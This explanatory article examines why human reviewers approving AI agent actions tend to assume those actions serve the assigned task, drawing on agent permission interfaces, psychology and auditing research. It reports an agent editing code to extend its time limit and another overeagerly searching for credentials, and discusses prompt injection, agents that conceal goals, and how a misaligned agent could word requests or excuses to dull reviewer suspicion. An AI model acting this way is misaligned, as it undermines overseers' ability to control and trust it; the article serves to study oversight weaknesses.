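# How human reviewers come to assume that an AI agent's actions serve its assigned task

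## How people approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. A large language model interprets the user's request and works out the steps, and tools carry them out on a computer or an online service. A chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent can mistakenly delete a file or send a message by itself. Vendors therefore make agents stop at certain points and wait for a person, the reviewer, to approve or reject what they propose. The reviewer is often the user who set the task.

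According to *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, users of an AI agent hand over discretion as well as labour, because they state a goal and the agent decides how to pursue it. The primer calls the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". One of its examples is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A person could in principle catch such a problem before handing over the task, while the agent plans, while it works, or in the finished output. Most agent products concentrate on the planning and working stages, where they prompt users to approve written plans and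 single actions.

### What a permission prompt contains

A permission prompt is a request to approve or reject one action before it runs. Suppose a system administrator tells an agent to find out why a company's nightly backup fails. The agent reads the backup script and the error log, then stops and asks the administrator for permission to read a file that holds the password for the service that stores the backups.

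Products differ in what they show the administrator at that moment. The code editor Visual Studio Code shows the tool's name and input parameters, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. For the backup agent, these would be a file-reading tool and the path of the password file. The coding tool Cursor can show a card with the full path and the reason for the prompt, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. The reason concerns the rule that triggered the prompt, such as a company policy on files outside the project folder, and does not explain why the agent requested the file.

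Some requests also include a short description, such as "check storage credentials", which helps a reviewer who cannot easily parse a long command. But the agent under review writes that description. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering account of the company's coding agent, explains that Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from its automated reviewer because an agent could write persuasive rationalisations, whereas human reviewers usually see such prose.

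The prompt leaves out most of what a reviewer would need to judge the action's purpose. It does not show what the agent will do with the password, which becomes part of the text the agent works from after the read and is available to any later step. It also does not show which log line led the agent to this file, though the reviewer may be able to scroll back and look. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that an approver would have to keep in mind the agent's goals, multi-step plan, current state and earlier actions at each decision. They argue that current interfaces do not support this, and that a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

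One approval can also cover actions the reviewer hasn't seen. Visual Studio Code offers approval for one use, for the session or permanently, and a reviewer can extend approval for a file to its folder. If the file is in a Git repository (a project folder under version control), the folder option covers the whole repository. A reviewer who picks it to avoid interruptions has approved reads of files that no prompt has yet named. For commands, a reviewer can approve a prefix, which then covers the same command with other arguments. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which amounts to allowing nearly anything.

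A rejection is more informative if the reviewer gives a reason. Claude Code passes the reviewer's comment to the agent, which continues working and can take the objection into account. If the reviewer rejects an action in the main conversation without commenting, the agent's turn ends.

### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the reviewer accepts a whole sequence of written steps before work begins. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes up the changes it proposes. The reviewer can send the plan back with corrections or rewrite it in a text editor. After approving it, the reviewer can choose to check each edit by hand or let an automated reviewer take over. In Google's coding platform Antigravity, the user similarly reads an implementation plan and clicks "Proceed". Google warns in its tutorial that the user may still get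 separate permission requests afterward.

A plan shows the reviewer how each step fits with the others, which a single permission prompt does not. If the plan is "Read the storage password, test whether it still works, report the result", the reviewer can ask why the agent would test the login from this machine, and whether it needs the password itself or only the date it last changed. People do seem to engage more with plans. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts.

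The weakness of approving a plan is that it only describes the agent's actions. Experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. But the agent may change its approach when it meets errors, and the step "test whether the password works" doesn't specify which command it will run or where that command will send the password. A permission prompt shows the exact command but almost none of the intention behind it.

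Plan approval also fits some tasks badly. The backup job is a diagnosis, so most of the work is reading. An agent in plan mode may do that reading while it prepares the plan, so it may already have opened the password file by the time the administrator has a plan to approve.

### The stated-task presumption

The administrator who sees the prompt about the password file knows the stated task, meaning the task as given to the agent, and immediately thinks of a sensible reason for the request. Backups fail when a password has expired or when somebody changed it on the storage service without updating the script, so an agent looking for the fault would have reason to check the file.

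An agent collecting the password so that it could copy the company's stored backups to an outside server could make the same request. Copying the backups is an alternative plan, meaning a course of action other than the stated task in which the proposed action would also make sense. Both plans start with the same step, down to the path in the prompt, so the administrator can't tell them apart from what the box shows. An administrator who approves the request has probably not compared them.

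*Stated-task presumption* is a descriptive label for what the administrator did. Reviewers who do this assume by default that a proposed action is a means to the stated task, until they have a reason to think otherwise. Researchers have no settled term for this, and much of the relevant evidence comes from studies in neighbouring fields, such as auditing and psychology, whose participants were not reviewing AI agents.

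Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users have formed no view of the action's purpose, whereas reviewers who do read a request may presume that the action serves the assigned task. A conscientious administrator may look at the path, recognise the file, ask whether a backup job would need it, correctly conclude that it would, and approve. Sending fewer prompts might make fatigued users more attentive, but it would not obviously help the administrator, whose question was too narrow.

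Trusting an agent's competence is different from assuming that its actions serve its task. An administrator may think an agent is mediocre and expect a password check to find nothing wrong, but still approve it because it takes no effort. The administrator doubts that the check will help but assumes that it is meant to serve the task. Conversely, a person may think an agent is very skilled and, for that reason, want to know whose instructions it is following.

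Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Only one, the honest mistake, is a matter of competence: the agent misjudges how far the damage could spread, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The other three concern purpose or permission.

An *overeager action* is one that is meant to further the stated task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, similar to the backup example, an agent hit a login error partway through its task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials.

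A *hijacked agent* is one that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in material it reads. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, the backup agent might look up an error message on a web page where an attacker has left an instruction to send the storage password to a given address.

A *misaligned agent* pursues a goal that its developers and users did not intend. If it also conceals that goal, the approval prompt may not show it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hides its intent can still make a request that looks benign to OpenAI's automated reviewer. A person looking at the same request is no better able to detect that intent.

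### Who reviews at the end of 2026

Agents take a growing share of their actions without prompting a person for approval. In March 2026 Claude Code asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. From 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions in the user's place. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic justified the switch partly with an experiment in which paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did. In late October the company extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, though users and organisations can choose another mode and some regulated customers start in manual mode.

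Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Microsoft gives similar advice for the agent that operates its Azure cloud services. It recommends that a person approve actions on production systems and critical infrastructure, and that the agent run autonomously in test environments and on trusted recurring tasks.

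Other vendors have not all followed Anthropic. OpenAI released automated review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026 but kept it optional. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, requests go to the user unless the user changes the setting. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of a newer permissions guide, advises people to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Cursor moved before Anthropic did. It withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode from new users on 22 May 2026 and made automated review the recommended default a week later.

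| Product | Who answers a request by default | Other arrangements | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automated reviewer | Manual mode, in which a person approves most edits, commands and network access | Anthropic |
| Cursor, on the user's computer | Automated reviewer, for calls that are neither pre-approved nor confined to a sandbox | A list of pre-approved actions, with a person approving the rest | Cursor |
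| Codex | The user | Automated reviewer, if the user turns it on | OpenAI |
| GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code | The user | Automated reviewer, with the user deciding whatever it does not approve | Microsoft |
| Azure operations agent | A person, for infrastructure operations | Autonomous mode | Microsoft |

Even where a person is still the default reviewer, they see only some of the agent's actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can read files, edit the project and run routine commands without asking. It stops for approval when it needs to go further, for instance to reach the internet. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Cursor's cloud agents run on dedicated machines and never ask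 for approval.

Automated review also changes which actions users are asked to approve. If Cursor's reviewer blocks an action and the agent concludes that it still makes sense, Cursor asks the user. Claude Code goes back to asking its user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Users who answer these prompts are judging requests that an automated check has already refused, rather than routine commands.

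Whether the administrator sees the request for the password file therefore depends on the product and its settings. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project folder without approval, though Cursor added a mode that requires approval on 1 October 2026. Claude Code prompts the user, even in auto mode, the first time the agent's file tools try to access something outside the working folder. The user can respond by allowing all such reads from then on. If the administrator did that last week for a harmless file, the agent can open the password file today without a prompt.

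## How observers read a purpose into an action

Psychologists who study how people understand one another's actions think that inferring a purpose from an action is a puzzle, although the administrator thought of a reason for the password request almost at once and didn't notice one. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) imagine a friend in a kitchen who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink, and the pouring itself may not show which. They call this an inverse problem, because many different goals could have produced the same movement. An observer can solve it only by adding assumptions, so the answer is only as reliable as those assumptions.

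Csibra and Gergely describe several ways in which people infer a goal from an action. Observers may remember what the action led to before and expect the same result. They may imagine performing it themselves and ask why they would do it. Or they may look for an outcome that the action would bring about efficiently in the circumstances. The administrator can use all of these and reach the same conclusion, that the file was opened to fix a login. Staff usually open it for that purpose, the administrator would do the same, and reading it is a quick way to check for an expired password.

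Each method can go wrong, though. Imagining oneself in the actor's place works only if the actor resembles the observer, and Csibra and Gergely rule it out where the two obviously differ, as with a non-human actor. An observer who judges efficiency may attribute the wrong goal if they know too little about the situation.

### The expectation of efficient action

People expect efficiency from a very early age. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested one-year-olds by measuring how long they looked, since infants look longer at events they do not expect. Gergely describes the procedure in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the block and showed two new versions. In one, the small circle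 made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight across.

The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was familiar and the straight path was new. A control group had first seen the same jump with the block behind the small circle, where it obstructed nothing. Those infants looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. The first group had apparently understood the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, and expected a shorter route once nothing was in the way.

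In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) attribute the result to what they call the teleological stance. The infant relates an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation through a "principle of rational action", the assumption that actions serve to reach goals by the most efficient means available. This does not require the infant to attribute a mind to the circle. Similarly, a reviewer can treat an AI agent's actions as steps towards an end without believing that the agent wants anything.

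According to Gergely, one-year-olds who can see any two of three elements (the action, the goal and the constraints) can infer the third. If they see the action and the constraints, they can infer a hidden goal. If they see the action and the goal, they can infer a hidden obstacle that would make the action sensible.

The hidden-obstacle case most closely matches a reviewer's position. The reviewer already has a goal in mind, the stated task, and sees the action in the prompt, but has to infer a circumstance that connects them. The administrator assumes that a password has expired. If the agent asked for something stranger, the same habit would lead the administrator to assume a stranger circumstance, such as a backup script that takes its settings from an unexpected place, and to keep believing that the agent was pursuing the task. The infant studies did not test this, and applying findings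 about animated circles to adults reviewing software is an extrapolation.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the adult version of the habit as a strategy for prediction, which he calls the "intentional stance". An observer first decides to treat something as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett applies the strategy to people, animals and some machines. He writes, for example, that a chess computer will not take your knight, because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. Few players could predict that from the computer's circuits.

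In Dennett's procedure, the observer considers a system's purpose before predicting what it will do. A reviewer who takes the stated task as that purpose will attribute beliefs and desires that fit it. By default, the observer attributes the desires the system ought to have. Attributing bizarre or harmful desires requires a special story about how they arose. An administrator who suspected the agent of collecting passwords to steal the backups would need such a story, and nothing in the prompt suggests one.

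Dennett judges the strategy by whether its predictions come true. A correct prediction would not settle the administrator's case, because a thief would also ask for the password file.

### Working backwards from a path

Liu and Spelke (2016) trace the assumption that agents seek rewards and limit their effort through Dennett, Gergely and Csibra, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), who turned it into a mathematical model. In their model, presented in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, an observer reverses ordinary planning, which goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. For each possible goal, the observer judges how likely a roughly efficient agent with that goal would be to act this way, and combines that likelihood with how plausible the goal was beforehand.

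In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Every animation stopped before the alien arrived. The participants then chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were compared with it.

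Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the output of four models. A model that gave each alien one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that let the goal change along the way reached 0.97, and one that allowed an intermediate stop reached 0.93. But a crude rule, that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the 0.97 correlation alone is weak evidence that people reason as the theory describes.

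Better evidence comes from mazes in which the last step fitted A and B equally well but the whole path fitted A better. Some aliens walked round the wall although it had a gap. An alien bound for B would have taken the shorter route through the gap. Participants took this into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the two were about equally likely under the crude rule.

A reviewer could reason in the same way. If the date of the last password change would answer the administrator's question, an agent that asks for the password itself has passed up a more modest step. But the administrator can conclude this only if they know that the date is available, whereas everyone who watched the maze could see the gap.

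The experimenters had printed all the possible goals on the screen, and when a path was about equally direct for A and B, participants gave the two similar ratings. This suggests that people do not automatically settle on one purpose when an action fits two, at least when both are in front of them. The administrator sees only the repair of the backups and would have to think of the theft unaided. On the inverse-planning account, an observer weighs the goals under consideration, so a goal that never comes to mind gets no weight, however well it fits the action. The administrator may therefore have erred by not considering theft, rather than by weighing the purposes badly.

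Another of the group's experiments was closer to the reviewer's situation because it marked only one goal. Its 23 participants watched aliens travel to that goal and then judged which of two routes an alien would take from a new starting point. When the earlier paths had all bent through the same empty square for no visible reason, participants inferred a stop there and expected the next path to include it. Reviewers may similarly assume that an odd action serves the assigned task. The experiment could not show whether anyone suspected a different destination, since both routes ended at the marked goal.

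### The purpose of a conversation and the purpose of a task

Listeners make a similar assumption about remarks. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the example of two people discussing a friend who has started work at a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener assumes that the remark about prison is relevant to the question and looks for a connection, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might be tempted by the money.

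Grice used the term "cooperative principle" for the expectation that people in a conversation will contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that stage, other things being equal. He regarded talk as one kind of purposeful behaviour and found the same expectation in shared work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, though it might be useful later.

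Reviewers use an agent's stated task to judge which actions to expect and roughly when, much as listeners use the accepted purpose of a conversation to judge which remarks to expect. After a login error, a request for the password file looks to the administrator like just what the task requires. If the agent made the same request before opening the backup log, the administrator might wonder why it came so early.

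Grice also saw that people can cooperate on an immediate aim while their later aims conflict. Two people may mend a car together, for example, while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. Until the engine starts, their help is real and looks the same as a friend's. An agent with a goal of its own might likewise repair the backups properly, and a reviewer who watched the repair would learn little about what the agent would do next.

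The parallel is limited because an agent that opens a file may not be communicating anything, whereas the speaker in the bank example chose an out-of-place remark so that the listener would work out the hint. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, distinguishes two fundamentally different ways to read intentions from behaviour: an observer can take an action as aimed at a goal or as referring to something. A listener who hears a blatantly irrelevant remark searches for a connection and usually finds one, because the speaker intended it. An irrelevant file access may have no connection to the task, but a reviewer who searches for one can probably still find something. The short description in a permission prompt does communicate, since the agent writes it for a reader.

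Grice's reasons for assuming that speakers cooperate do not transfer easily to AI agents, so reviewers who extend the assumption to agents need some other reason. His "dull" but adequate answer was that people do cooperate in conversation. They learned to in childhood, and telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. He also hoped to show that cooperation was rational, but was not certain that he could. A language model did not learn to cooperate in childhood, and it is far from obvious that lying takes it any extra effort.

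### People overseeing a web agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed people overseeing a GUI agent, an AI agent that operates websites by clicking and typing as a person would. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with an everyday task, such as buying a product or posting a comment, and one dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing.

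Twenty-two participants each did eight of the tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that OpenAI launched in 2025. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns. To oversee Operator, they watched a recording of it working, with its written plan beside the live page. They could pause the recording, and letting it continue counted as approval, while skipping the task counted as disagreement.

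Participants typically intervened at the first sign of something unexpected, such as when Operator did not scroll through the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices without further deliberation, which is close to the stated-task presumption in practice. Thirteen participants said they had to infer the intent behind the agent's choices because the interface showed what it was doing but not why. One asked why it was buying a particular product and assumed that it must be the cheapest, which presupposes that Operator was trying to serve the buyer.

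Participants focused on the path the agent had chosen. Four said they looked only at the item Operator selected, and so missed manipulative claims attached to other products. Two inspected only the tab it had opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, participants answered no 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% of the time when working alone.

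Participants fell for fewer tricks when they supervised the agent. Tang and colleagues write that this was true in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table supports a smaller number.

| Avoidance with oversight, compared with working alone | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | Harmful default settings, from 33% to 80%; trick questions, from 46% to 82% |
| Equal | 4 | False urgency, 100% both times |
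| Lower | 2 | Forced registration, from 40% to 25%; misleading claims about what others do, from 100% to 91% |

The figure of 14 is right only if it includes the four ties. All four were at 100% in both conditions, so oversight could not improve them, and ten tasks out of 16 is still a clear majority. The individual percentages are unreliable because about eleven people did each task in each condition, so the drop from 100% to 91% amounts to one person.

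Operator probably accounts for part of the gain. In an earlier phase of the study, it worked without an overseer, avoiding 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. So on most tasks, the overseers were watching an agent that would have avoided the dark pattern anyway. Overseers did worst on the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, with avoidance between 25% and 82%. People working alone also found those five the hardest, so it is unclear from these figures whether a request for confirmation made anyone more careful.

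The rest of the gain came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, and so avoided manipulations they had not identified. Stopping at anything odd is sensible when harmful actions also look odd, but it would not have helped the administrator, who saw nothing odd in a request for the password file. In this study, the deception came from the websites, and Operator pursued its assigned task throughout. The results show that people guess at an agent's intent and look where it looks, but not whether the same people would notice an agent that was following another plan.

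### How the presumption differs from other biases

Psychologists have named several tendencies that could lead the administrator to approve. Truth bias, a term from research on lie detection, is the tendency to believe what other people say. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Researchers have studied automation bias in pilots, doctors and other groups.

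The stated-task presumption overlaps with truth bias, confirmation bias and automation bias, but it concerns what an action is for. Truth bias requires a statement to believe, but the administrator could think of a reason for the request even if the prompt contained only a file path. Confirmation bias requires an existing belief, which the presumption may supply. An administrator who has decided that the agent is checking an expired password may then search the log for login errors and pay less attention to an unfamiliar server address. Automation bias depends on the request coming from a machine, but the presumption would apply equally to a human contractor who was repairing the backups and asked for the same file.

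These differences lead to different predictions about the password request:

| Tendency | What should change the administrator's decision |
|---|---|
| Stated-task presumption | Somebody names a second purpose that the request would also serve |
| Truth bias | The prompt omits the agent's description, or the administrator learns that the agent has given false ones |
| Confirmation bias | Somebody else gathers the evidence, including evidence against the first explanation |
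| Automation bias | The same request comes from a human colleague |

The predictions come from the definitions, not from experiments on reviewers, and several tendencies may act on the same decision. An experimenter could separate them by varying one feature of the prompt at a time. Truth bias would explain little of reviewers' behaviour if they approved as often without a description as with one, and automation bias would explain little if they approved as often for a contractor as for an agent.

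Confirmation bias is harder to separate from the presumption, because both favour the first explanation. When contrary evidence appears, a reviewer who merely presumes should revise quickly, while one with confirmation bias should resist the evidence or explain it away. Participants in the maze experiment changed their ratings at once when an alien that had seemed to be heading for A turned towards B. But they had no stake in their first answer, and B had been on the screen all along.

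## How a supplied explanation limits the alternatives a reviewer considers

The administrator thought of a reason for the password request without help, but many prompts include one. If the agent attaches a description such as "check storage credentials", the administrator reads an explanation before having to think of one.

Auditors checking a company's accounts are often in the same position. When a figure looks odd, they ask the managers who prepared it, and the managers usually have an explanation. Accounting researchers have studied for decades how such explanations affect auditors' judgment, but their results apply to reviewers of AI agents only by analogy.

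### The auditor's task

Much of this research concerns analytical procedures, in which an auditor estimates what a figure should be and compares the estimate with the company's recorded figure. Suppose a manufacturer's gross profit (its sales minus the cost of the goods it sold) has risen much faster than its sales. The finance director says raw materials became cheaper. That may be true, but leaving some costs out of the accounts would produce the same rise. The auditor needs evidence that would distinguish between these explanations, such as suppliers' invoices.

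Auditors make a Type II error when they accept an innocent explanation but the accounts are wrong. The equivalent in agent review is a miss, in which the reviewer approves a harmful action.

Under auditing standards, a manager's answer is not sufficient evidence by itself, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (2019). But the article cites research suggesting that as many as a third of auditors may not always look for evidence to support such an answer.

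A client's explanation could mislead an auditor by keeping other causes from coming to mind, by influencing what evidence the auditor looks for, or by seeming more credible than the evidence justifies. These problems call for different remedies. A list of other possible causes would help an auditor who had not thought of them, but it might do little for one who reads the list and still prefers the client's explanation.

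### Whether other causes come to mind

Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, describes several earlier experiments in which auditors struggled to think of alternatives. In one, by Bedard and Biggs, 12 of 42 auditors adopted an incomplete explanation from the client. In another by the same researchers, auditors could see the pattern in the accounts but had difficulty recalling a cause that fit it.

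Heiman (1990) asked auditors to evaluate a client's explanation. Many thought of no more than two alternatives, and those auditors then rated the client's explanation as more likely than they had before. They may have taken their short list as a sign that there was little else to consider. In a study outside auditing, Mehle (1982) found that participants listed only some of the possible causes of a problem but believed their lists were complete. An administrator who tries to think of other purposes for the password request, and comes up with few, might therefore approve it with more confidence than if they had not tried.

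Ballou also ran an experiment in which auditors did a job similar to a reviewer's. The 78 participants, all managers or senior auditors, checked a colleague's written work on a bank. A key financial ratio had fallen sharply, and the colleague had given an innocent explanation without ruling out an error in the accounts. Some participants had to write notes on any problems they saw, as supervising auditors normally do. Few of their notes mentioned another cause or a reason to doubt the explanation, and they were more inclined to accept the colleague's conclusion than participants who wrote none. Ballou suggests that writing the notes used up attention they needed for thinking about alternatives. A one-page reminder to consider other causes, including errors and fraud, made participants less inclined to accept the conclusion. The experiment measured how readily participants accepted a weakly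 supported explanation. It did not test whether they would have caught a false one, because the accounts contained no actual error.

It is less clear that the supplied explanation is what limits the alternatives, since people may think of few causes even without one. Heiman warned that a partial list of causes could make the remaining ones harder to recall, an effect psychologists call output interference. But in *Impact of the timing of receipt of an inherited explanation*, Green (2004) gave auditors an explanation either before or after they had produced their own. Green reported results consistent with a "facilitation effect", in which an explanation helps people think of others.

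"Check storage credentials" may bring three explanations to the administrator's mind instead of one: an expired password, a changed password and a locked account. All three rest on the assumption that the agent is repairing the backups, so considering them would not bring the administrator any closer to thinking of theft.

### What people do with the evidence

Auditors can also misjudge clearly visible causes. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, gave 59 senior auditors the case of a manufacturer that had overstated its gross profit by $1 million because it had not updated the standard costs in its books to match actual production costs. The auditors, who averaged about four years' experience, read three years of audited accounts and estimated the current year's gross profit. The researchers showed 31 of them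 the company's own figure, about $20 million, before they made the estimate. The other 28 saw it only afterwards.

A manager in the case then asked the auditors to investigate the rise in profit. They all received the same five possible causes. Two were innocent (cheaper raw materials and a shift towards more profitable products), and three were accounting errors, one of which was the actual cause. The auditors rated each cause, read the result of one audit test for each, ranked the tests by relevance and chose the best explanation.

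| | Saw the company's figure first (31 auditors) | Saw it after estimating (28 auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Average likelihood of the innocent causes, from 1 to 10 | 6.58 | 5.81 |
| Average likelihood of the errors, from 1 to 10 | 4.73 | 5.17 |
| Ranked the decisive test as most relevant | 6 auditors | 16 auditors |
| Chose the real cause | 12.9% | 53.6% |

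The company's figure shifted the first group's estimates towards it, so the reported profit surprised them less. They then rated the innocent causes as clearly more likely than the errors, while the second group made no significant distinction. Even among the six people in the first group who ranked the decisive test first, only two chose the real cause, compared with 14 of the 16 who ranked it first in the second group. These subgroups are small, but the difference in the final row is large for an experiment of this size.

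Investigating the profit barely changed the first group's view of it. They rated its reasonableness 6.5 on a ten-point scale before investigating and 6.2 afterwards. The second group's rating rose from 4.3 to 5.1, even though the profit was wrong.

Pike and colleagues varied whether the auditors knew the company's figure, so they did not directly test the effect of a supplied explanation. But their result differs from that of the maze experiment, in which people weighed two goals fairly when both were on the screen. The auditors also had the alternatives in front of them, yet those who had started from the company's number still discounted the errors. Naming a second purpose for the password request might therefore not be enough to make an administrator who has already accepted the first weigh both fairly.

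Confirmation bias may also limit which evidence people look for. Ballou cites an experiment by Koriat and colleagues (1980) in which participants gave reasons for their own answers unprompted but gave reasons against them only when told to. Inspectors have seen the same tendency in real audits. According to Journal of Accountancy, staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reported in 2017 that some auditors had sought only evidence that would support what management told them.

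Management can also influence where an auditor looks. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, asked auditors to examine financial statements containing an intentional error that let the company meet an earnings target. In some versions, management warned the auditors about risks in other accounts. When those accounts were free of errors, the auditors were unlikely to find the intentional error. They were most likely to find it when management had planted easily found errors in those accounts, perhaps because finding a few mistakes made them suspicious of the rest.

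A misaligned agent would therefore do better to direct its reviewer to something that will pass a check. It might describe the password request as a "read-only check of storage credentials". The administrator could correctly confirm that the command only reads the file and feel that they had checked the request, without having asked where the password goes next.

Checking someone else's work may partly offset a reviewer's tendency to confirm its conclusion. Ballou describes a study by Libby and Trotman (1993) in which auditors checking a colleague's conclusion remembered more of the information that conflicted with it than of the information that agreed.

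### How an explanation gains credibility

An explanation can become more convincing simply because someone has spelled it out. In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) asked auditors about an innocent cause for an unusual change in a company's gross margin. Auditors became more confident in that cause if they wrote down why it might be right, and less confident if they wrote down why it might be wrong.

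When auditors argued both for and against the cause, Koonce expected the argument they wrote first to have more influence, but the results weakly suggested the opposite. Auditors who argued against the cause first seemed more likely to accept it than those who argued for it first. Starting with the case against was also significantly harder, which suggests that people may need to understand an explanation before they can criticise it.

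The effect may be weaker for the administrator, who clicks "approve" without writing anything, because reading the agent's short description takes less work than composing an argument. But a company that made reviewers record why they approved each action, hoping to make them more careful, could instead strengthen their belief in the agent's explanation. Asking them to record why the request might be a bad idea would be closer to what lowered participants' belief during Koonce's experiments.

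A false explanation can also distort what an auditor remembers. A Journal of Accountancy article describes research by Brewster, who co-wrote the article, on auditors who did not understand a client's business well. If they listened carefully to a client's lies, they could later recall those lies, when asked what they knew, instead of accurate facts they had worked out for themselves. Paying close attention may therefore leave such auditors worse off, which casts doubt on advice that reviewers should simply read an agent's reasons more carefully.

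An explanation can make an auditor less sceptical even after the auditor has found a misstatement. Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, ran two experiments on how managers explain a deliberate misstatement once an auditor has discovered it. A manager can offer a justification, which presents the behaviour as appropriate, or an excuse, which presents it as unintentional. Managers chose excuses like "I forgot" to cover fraud by omission, such as leaving information out of a document. Auditors who heard these excuses became less sceptical, particularly about omissions.

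Hamilton (2020) reports in *Error or Fraud?* that auditors were less sceptical of a transaction that a company had left out than of one it had recorded wrongly. The paper also reports that managers chose to omit critical information rather than provide misleading information, so they preferred the kind of fraud that auditors were more willing to attribute to forgetfulness.

Suppose the administrator finds in the log that the agent also opened the payroll system's password file and left this out of its summary. Asked why, the agent says it opened the file by mistake while looking for the backup settings and overlooked it when writing the summary. This could well be true, but evidence from auditors suggests that an excuse for an omission is the kind of answer that would lower the administrator's suspicion most. The administrator already knows the agent went beyond its task, so the excuse affects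 only what they think it intended.

### How far a reviewer resembles an auditor

A reviewer of agent actions is in some ways at a disadvantage compared with the auditors in these experiments. Auditing standards require auditors to look beyond the client's answer, and their training covers the common ways accounts go wrong. Pike and colleagues also gave their participants no time limit. The administrator may have no training in how agents fail and no duty to investigate, and has other work to do.

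Auditors also know why a client might mislead them. Managers want to meet earnings targets, and Luippold cites a survey at a conference sponsored by *CFO Magazine* in which 45% of the finance chiefs attending said senior executives had asked them to misrepresent their company's results. An administrator who doubts a coding tool has more trouble imagining a motive than an auditor who doubts a finance director.

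Perhaps the most important difference is that the auditors had a reason to be suspicious from the start. Their figure had moved too far, or a manager had told them to look into it, and they still accepted the innocent explanation. The administrator had no such reason for suspicion when reading the agent's description.

Other differences favour the reviewer. Auditors depend on the client for many of their documents, whereas the administrator can open the backup log and look for the login error without asking the agent. The administrator can also refuse the action before it happens, while the auditor examines figures the company has already recorded. And researchers chose cases in which the innocent explanation was wrong or unproven. The 12.9% who found the real cause therefore show how badly auditors can do on such a case. The figure doesn't measure how often accepting an explanation at work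 is a mistake, since many of those explanations are true.

Wanting the explanation to be true can mislead both the auditor and the administrator. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an auditor who has gone over budget has a reason to find the client's answer reasonable and may accept it without finding any support. The administrator wants the backups working by tonight. They also set the task, so a description that fits it will sound right to them in a way that a finance director's account of raw material prices would not.

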